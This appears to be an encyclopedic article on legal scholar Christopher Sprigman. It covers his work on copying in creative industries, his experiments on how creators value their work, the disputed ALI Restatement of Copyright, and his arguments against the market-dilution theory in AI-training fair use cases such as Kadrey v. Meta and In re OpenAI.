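*The Knockoff Economy* covers fashion, comedy, food, football and finance. A chef can't copyright the taste of a dish, a football coach can't stop rivals from running his new play, and banks long had little legal protection for new financial products. Yet people in all these fields keep inventing. NYU Law contrasts these fields with music, films and pharmaceuticals, which have stronger rights. According to Tushnet (2012), in *Review essay*, the book's message is that copying is all around us and is "not destroying creators' willingness to create."

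The book identifies several conditions that help an industry withstand copying, and no industry needs all of them. In fashion, tastes change quickly. Comedians penalize copying among themselves, and other researchers have described informal rules among French chefs and magicians. A restaurant sells an evening out, which a rival can't reproduce from the recipe. A head start helps in football and finance, since a team can win games before its opponents learn to defend against a play, and a bank can sign up clients before competitors offer the same product. In 2006 Raustiala and Sprigman had considered a head start as an explanation for fashion and largely rejected it. A strong brand helps too, because a copier can take the design but not the name.

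This list is useful for explaining how these industries survive copying, but it gives less support to the book's subtitle, *How Imitation Sparks Innovation*. Comedy, for example, became more original as comedians suppressed imitation. The cases also aren't a random sample, because Raustiala and Sprigman were looking for creative fields that thrive with little protection, and a field that had withered for lack of it would be hard to find and study. None of the conditions on the list does much to help a company that spends years testing a drug that another manufacturer can reproduce exactly. The later cases don't settle the 2006 article's question of whether fashion was a "paradox or paradigm", but they do support a more modest conclusion, that lawmakers should look at how a particular industry works before they extend its rights.

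### Haiku, paintings and the price of creative work

Sprigman's claims about these industries rest on case studies, which can show that people go on creating despite copying but not how much they would have created under a different law. He also ran experiments with Christopher Buccafusco of Chicago-Kent College of Law on a separate question, whether creators put a sensible price on their work. The answer matters to copyright because a novelist, for example, usually needs a publisher, and the law relies on the two of them to agree on terms. Psychologists had already found that people often demand much more to give up something they own than others will pay for it, a gap known as the endowment effect.

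Buccafusco and Sprigman (2010), in *Valuing Intellectual Property*, tested this with haiku, three-line poems. They recruited people around Charlottesville, mostly University of Virginia undergraduates, and paid each of them $15. "Authors" wrote a haiku for a contest in which an expert would award $50 to the best of ten poems. Each author then named the lowest price at which she would sell her chance of winning. She would keep the poem either way. "Bidders" read a poem and named the most they would pay for its chance of winning. "Owners" received the chance attached to someone else's poem and named a selling price.

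With ten poems competing for one $50 prize, an average poem's chance of winning was worth $5. Authors and owners both asked for more than four times that amount to sell that chance, and more than twice what bidders offered. Letting people read all ten poems first made no significant difference. In another version, the researchers drew the winner at random so that quality could not matter. Prices fell, but sellers still asked for more than buyers offered.

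The haiku had taken only five or ten minutes to write, and their authors did not ask for clearly higher prices than owners did. Buccafusco and Sprigman (2011), in *The Creativity Effect*, therefore repeated the contest with work that people had made for their own reasons. Painting students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago entered 20 paintings in two contests of ten, each with a $100 prize. Forty law students acted as owners and buyers. This time the creators asked for far more than the owners did.

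| Average price for a one-in-ten chance | Haiku contest, $50 prize | Haiku random draw, $50 prize | Painting contest, $100 prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators asked | $22.90 | $18.93 | $74.53 |
| Owners asked | $21.23 | $15.98 | $40.67 |
| Buyers offered | $10.38 | $5.60 | $17.88 |
| Value of an average chance | $5 | $5 | $10 |

Optimism seems to have been the main cause. On average, the painters gave themselves a 53 percent chance of winning, although only one in ten could win. Painters who felt more attached to their work, or had spent longer on it, did not ask for more money. In the haiku study, fear of regret also seemed to matter. Authors put their odds at 28 percent, which would make the chance worth $14, but they asked for about $21, perhaps because they would hate to sell the winning poem.

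The gap between sellers and buyers appeared in every version. The evidence for an extra gap between creators and owners is weaker. That gap appeared only in the painting study, where the researchers randomly assigned law students to be owners or buyers but had to take the painters from an art school. Art students may be more hopeful about art contests, or more willing to gamble, than law students. The painters had also owned their pictures for longer, and Buccafusco and Sprigman acknowledged that they could not separate the effect of creating something from the effect of owning it for a long time.

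If real creators behave the same way, some licenses that would benefit both sides never happen. A publisher may offer a fair price and an author may turn it down because she expects a bestseller. But the participants were selling a chance at a prize and could not haggle. Real authors often have agents who know the market, and they can take a royalty, a share of future sales, so the two sides don't have to agree in advance on how well a book will sell. Buccafusco and Sprigman doubted that royalties would close such a wide gap, and noted that they cost too much to administer for small deals. The problem is therefore likely to be worst for works of little commercial value, the same works that Sprigman thought automatic copyright had needlessly restricted.

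Their suggested remedies would weaken the creator's right to say no. One was to let people use some works without permission as long as they paid, as US law already allows for new recordings of songs. Another was to deny injunctions to owners who had not registered, which Sprigman later defended in his 2013 article on the Berne Convention. They also suggested that copyright might more often belong from the start to whoever commissioned a work. That might make licensing easier, but the author would lose the copyright. They presented these as ideas to test because they did not know whether the changes would do more good than harm.

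If this optimism also leads creators to overestimate their likely earnings before they start work, a shorter or narrower copyright might be enough to get them started. The experiments measured prices only after people had finished their poems and paintings, so they can't show whether this is true. Buccafusco and Sprigman were also wary of correcting creators' optimism, because a realistic view of the odds might stop some from trying.

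## What has he argued in the Restatement of Copyright and in the disputes over AI training?

As Reporter for the American Law Institute's Restatement of Copyright, Sprigman was supposed to describe the law as it is, or as a court might properly state it. His critics doubted from the start that he would keep that work separate from his scholarly arguments about what copyright law ought to be.

### How the Restatement took shape

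The American Law Institute (ALI) launched the project in 2014, and its members approved the last sections on May 20, 2025, according to its announcement, *Restatement of the Law, Copyright Is Approved* (2025). Sprigman led a team of four Associate Reporters, all law professors: Daniel Gervais, Lydia Loren, Anthony Reese and Molly Van Houweling. For each section, one of the five wrote most of the first draft, and all five edited it in weekly video calls. They produced 83 sections in eleven chapters, on subjects from what copyright protects to what a winning owner can recover. Each section opens with a short rule in bold type, known as black letter, and comments that explain it. Once approved, the rule and comments are ALI's official position, but the Reporters' notes at the end of the section are not.

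*Restating Copyright*, by Sprigman, Gervais and colleagues, describes three stages of approval. The Reporters first sent a Preliminary Draft to the project's Advisers, experts appointed by ALI, and to a consultative group of volunteer ALI members. Both groups commented in writing and at a day-long meeting. The Reporters then revised the draft and took it to the Council, ALI's governing body of about 65 judges, lawyers and academics, where it needed a majority. After another revision, it went to the annual meeting, where any member could propose an amendment before the vote.

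Over five annual meetings, members made 13 substantive motions to change the text. The Reporters accepted two, settled four by offering their own wording, and opposed six, all of which the members voted down. The member who made the remaining motion withdrew it. So the membership never forced a change on the Reporters. That could mean that the drafts were sound, or that the members, mostly non-specialists, deferred to the Reporters.

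### Restating a statute

The best-known Restatements cover fields that judges largely built, such as contracts and torts, but copyright rests on a federal statute. In 2018 Karyn Temple, then head of the Copyright Office, warned that ALI seemed to be creating "a pseudo-version of the Copyright Act". Sprigman replied, in NYU School of Law's *Christopher Jon Sprigman talks about leading ALI's first-ever Restatement of copyright law*, that on central questions such as what counts as infringement "the statute says not a word". That is a slight exaggeration, since the Act provides that anyone who violates an owner's exclusive rights is an infringer. But it gives no test for how much a defendant must have taken, so courts had to devise one. The Restatement mostly leaves out subjects for which Congress wrote detailed rules, such as music licensing.

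Shyam Balganesh, Peter Menell, David Nimmer and Jane Ginsburg, four copyright scholars who served as Advisers, made a more careful objection. Ginsburg had also disputed Sprigman's reading of the Berne Convention. The four accepted that ALI could restate a statutory field if the Reporters treated the job as interpreting a text and applied one method openly and consistently, but they thought the Reporters had done neither. They accused the team of rewording the Act "with strategic intent" and of citing its legislative history only when it suited them.

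ALI's director, Wood (2026), answered that the black letter quotes the statute "as much as practicable" and that earlier Restatements, including those on foreign relations and unfair competition, had also dealt with federal statutes. The four scholars had already rejected this comparison, because in those fields statutes were only one part of a larger body of judge-made law.

### The fair use section

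The dispute over section 6.12, on fair use, was about which cases matter most. Keith Kupferschmid runs the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, and took part in the project as a Liaison, the ALI's term for someone who speaks for an interest group. He complained in May 2025 that the Reporters gave more weight to rulings that found fair use and described rulings against it as narrow.

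His main example was *Authors Guild v. Google*, in which a federal appeals court in New York held in 2015 that Google could scan millions of books for a search tool that displayed short snippets. The court had said the case "tests the boundaries of fair use", but Kupferschmid thought the Restatement treated it as typical. He also thought parts of the ruling probably conflict with *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), and he faulted the section for not mentioning this. In *Warhol*, the Supreme Court ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation, which had licensed to a magazine a portrait of Prince based on a photographer's picture. The Court stressed that the portrait and the photograph served much the same purpose.

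The drafters defend the section by pointing to the role of judges. Sprigman and colleagues note that courts created fair use about a century before Congress put it in the 1976 Act, and that Congress, according to the House report on the Act, did not intend "to freeze the doctrine in the statute". Sprigman calls courts "at least equal partners" in developing this part of the law. This explains well why fair use belongs in a Restatement, but it does not answer the complaint about *Google* and *Warhol*. On the charge of imbalance, the Reporters mostly cited their process, saying that they had read and discussed every comment and that the Council and members had approved the result. The critics did get to comment, and Balganesh, Ginsburg and Menell submitted objections to two revised versions of the section in 2024 alone.

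### The resignations

The critics' best evidence of bias was a memo Sprigman wrote in September 2014. In it he said that copyright law was in a "bad state" and that a Restatement could help shape both current law and "the reformed law that in the long term we will almost certainly need". Opponents quoted the memo to ALI in 2015, and Kupferschmid did so again ten years later.

Sprigman's views did not disqualify him, because ALI's style manual, which Kupferschmid also quoted, expects a Reporter to "propose the better rule" and explain the choice. The four scholars also accepted that a Restatement involves judgment. The serious charge is that the text presents the Reporters' preferences as settled law. Kupferschmid asked ALI to relabel the project "Principles of the Law", the format it uses for recommendations, and to print a disclaimer that the text did not represent the views of many Advisers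 and Liaisons. ALI did neither. Wood's explanation was that readers already understand that a Restatement is not unanimous.

Arato, Cendali and colleagues (2025) then resigned in a letter with 14 names. One belonged to a participant who had died, and whose former firm wanted the name removed from the project. The four scholars resigned in a separate letter. In February 2026, Senators Thom Tillis and Adam Schiff, who lead the U.S. Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Intellectual Property (2026), sent ALI 14 questions and wrote that "over one third of the participants" had resigned. They cited a blog post by Kupferschmid, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senators Attack Objectivity of ALI's New Copyright Restatement* (2026). Wood counted 23 resignations, including six by Liaisons, among more than 180 participants, or about 13 percent.

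Both figures may be right. Wood's total includes the consultative group, which had more than 120 members. The Reporters count 54 Advisers over the decade and about half a dozen Liaisons, all chosen by ALI for their expertise or their stake in the subject. If nearly all of the 23 people who resigned came from those two groups, more than a third of the Advisers and Liaisons left.

Sprigman told NYU School of Law that some of those who resigned had never sent the Reporters a comment. He called the claim that his team had not listened to the others "simply not true" and said the team had adopted many suggestions, including some from people who opposed the project throughout. He also thought some Advisers from the content industries were unhappy because they could not influence ALI by lobbying. That explanation does not fit the four scholars, who listed about 40 sets of comments and motions they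 had filed, alone or with others, since 2015. His description of the substantive disagreements as "relatively minor" is also hard to accept when scholars of their standing left over them.

The critics also objected to the procedure. Kupferschmid said that after the first few years the Advisers rarely got to discuss a revised draft before it went to the Council. The Reporters say they circulated every later draft to the Advisers for written comment. But many Advisers were not ALI members and so had no vote. The senators asked what share of those who voted knew copyright law. Wood's eight-page reply gives no figure. Wood says Council members and ALI members outside the field help make the text intelligible to judges, who are mostly generalists too.

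The Restatement takes no position on whether AI companies may train their models on copyrighted works. Sprigman explained that "there is no law yet on that particular point to restate", though he expected judges to rely on the principles in the fair use chapter. The first rulings on generative AI came in June 2025, a month after the final vote.

### Market dilution in *Kadrey v. Meta*

In 2023, Sprigman, Pamela Samuelson and Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, submitted comments to the Copyright Office for its study of AI and copyright.

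Authors who sue AI companies have trouble showing harm to the market for their work, which is the fourth fair use factor. If a chatbot reproduced a whole novel, the harm would be obvious, because readers could use the copy instead of buying the book. But most of what these models write copies no particular book. Market dilution is a theory of how those outputs could still harm the market for the authors' work.

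Judge Vince Chhabria set out the theory in *Kadrey v. Meta*, the suit 13 authors brought over Llama. He reasoned that people can use a model trained on copied books to produce enormous numbers of books on the same topics or in the same genres, at almost no cost. These books can compete for sales with the books in the training data even if they infringe no one's copyright. He thought this competition should count against fair use because the copying made it possible. A critical analysis in Lawfare quotes his conclusion that training on protected works without permission would be illegal "in many circumstances."

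Two days earlier, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup had rejected a claim of this kind of harm, comparing AI training to teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria disagreed, writing that teaching children "is not remotely like" building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with very little time or creativity, according to Transformer's *The AI copyright question has no easy answers*.

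Meta still won, because the authors had barely argued dilution and offered very little evidence of it. Chhabria stressed that he was not declaring Meta's training lawful. His remarks on dilution were not needed to decide the case, so they are dicta, which no other judge has to follow.

The Copyright Office adopted a similar theory in its 2025 report on AI training. A law professor's abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Yoo on Market Dilution, Fair Use, and AI* (2026) summarizes the argument that AI outputs together may reduce sales of human-authored works, even if no output closely resembles a work in the training data. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, a law review article that considers the theory unconstitutional, reports that the Office conceded this was "uncharted territory".

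### The *Science* article

Sprigman, Samuelson and Abhishek Nagaraj published their reply in *Science* on October 29, 2026. Their legal objection is that copyright has never treated this sort of competition as harm, and the Copyright Office's phrase suggests that they are right about the history. An author owns the expression in her book but not its genre. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes the same point in an example quoted by Kang (2026) in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*: if readers buy non-infringing romances written with AI instead of Julia Quinn's *Bridgerton*, copyright gives her no right to keep those books off the market.

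Chhabria's side can reasonably answer that a human rival who writes a Regency romance has not copied Quinn's novels into a training set, whereas an AI company has, and it needs fair use to excuse that copying. The fourth fair use factor is "the effect of the use upon the potential market" for the copied work. Those words do not require the harm to come from an output that resembles the original. Sprigman adds that limit, and he can defend it by pointing to how courts have understood market harm until now. Christopher Yoo, whose abstract appears on Legal Theory Blog, thinks that showing that an output does not infringe is not enough to settle the matter, and neither is showing that training lost an author some sales.

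The article's conceptual objection is that the theory assumes every work is made either entirely by people or entirely by machines. Sprigman and his co-authors expect most works to be hybrids. One novelist might use AI to fix a few sentences, while another might let it write nearly everything. Whether such books "flood the market" depends on whether they count as human work. Sprigman told NYU Law that if people contribute a good deal to them, the result is more human creativity, which copyright is meant to encourage.

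That is a good reply to the fear that AI will replace human authors, but a much weaker one to an individual author whose sales fall. The fourth factor concerns the market for the copied book, not the total amount of human creativity, and she loses a sale whether the reader buys a hybrid novel or a wholly machine-made one instead of hers. Sprigman accepts that hybrids may mean more competition for authors who write without AI. His work on fashion left a similar gap, since an industry can thrive on copying while particular designers lose by it. He has to rely on the legal objection to dismiss the individual author's loss.

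The empirical objection is that nobody can predict how AI will affect the market without first knowing how people use it, how that use will change, and how much of the creativity in a work made partly with AI is human. Sprigman and Chhabria disagree less on this point than they seem to, because Chhabria, though he thought serious harm likely, ruled against authors who had not proved it.

Finally, Sprigman argues that if dilution proves to be a problem, Congress should deal with it, not the courts. Congress could create a fund for authors or set a standard fee for training, whereas a judge deciding fair use must either excuse the copying or not. But Sprigman also holds that courts are at least equal partners in developing fair use and that Congress left them free to adapt it. His opponents could reasonably ask why, in that case, a judge should wait for Congress before considering a new kind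 of market harm.

### *In re OpenAI*

The theory is now before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. *In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* combines more than a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft by *The New York Times*, other publishers and a proposed class of book authors. Both sides have asked Stein to decide without a trial whether training on the plaintiffs' works was fair use. According to Sag's *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, Stein's ruling would be the first on that question in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes New York, and the first anywhere on news publishers' claims.

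Sprigman and Samuelson filed an amicus brief in the case, docket entry 2380. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, lists it among those that support neither party. Briefs in that group can still take sides on particular issues. Hendrix lists Sag's separate brief there too, yet Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, calls the training "highly transformative" and market dilution a set of "speculative collective harms" that individual rights fit poorly. He accepts that some indirect substitution for an author's expression might count as harm.

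Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs, of which 29 support the plaintiffs, 19 support the defendants and eight support neither. At least 44 discuss dilution. The US government told Stein in September that training is fair use and that dilution is a "deeply flawed" theory, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (2026).

In a brief for the plaintiffs, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that training is not transformative and that, even if it were, that would not decide the case. It also argues that *Warhol* seriously weakened the rulings OpenAI relies on, and that Google's book search differed from AI training. The brief reopens the argument over the Restatement's fair use section, citing, among other sources, the comments that Balganesh, Ginsburg and Menell sent ALI on a 2023 draft.

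The Alliance has another theory of market harm, which would still apply if Stein agreed with Sprigman about dilution. It argues that AI companies already pay for some of the material they use, so a company that copies without paying deprives owners of licensing income. The brief lists deals by the Associated Press, Axel Springer, *The New York Times* and the large record labels. Sag replies that owners cannot control the market for a transformative use, that some of these payments buy access to material or avoid a lawsuit, and that nobody could license works on the scale of the internet. The deals do show that large publishers can sell this material, but they are weaker evidence that a novelist with one out-of-print book could. An AI company might struggle even to find that novelist, as Kahle's archives struggled to find the owners of old books.

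In October Stein struck out a study that the plaintiffs had offered as evidence of dilution, as Albanese (2026) reports in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus*. The study suggested that AI-written books were displacing human ones. OpenAI's lawyers said that its author had failed to disclose a conflict of interest over funding. The author denies the conflict, but the plaintiffs did not oppose the request to strike it. Stein had not yet ruled on fair use when Kang surveyed the briefs on November 20, 2026.
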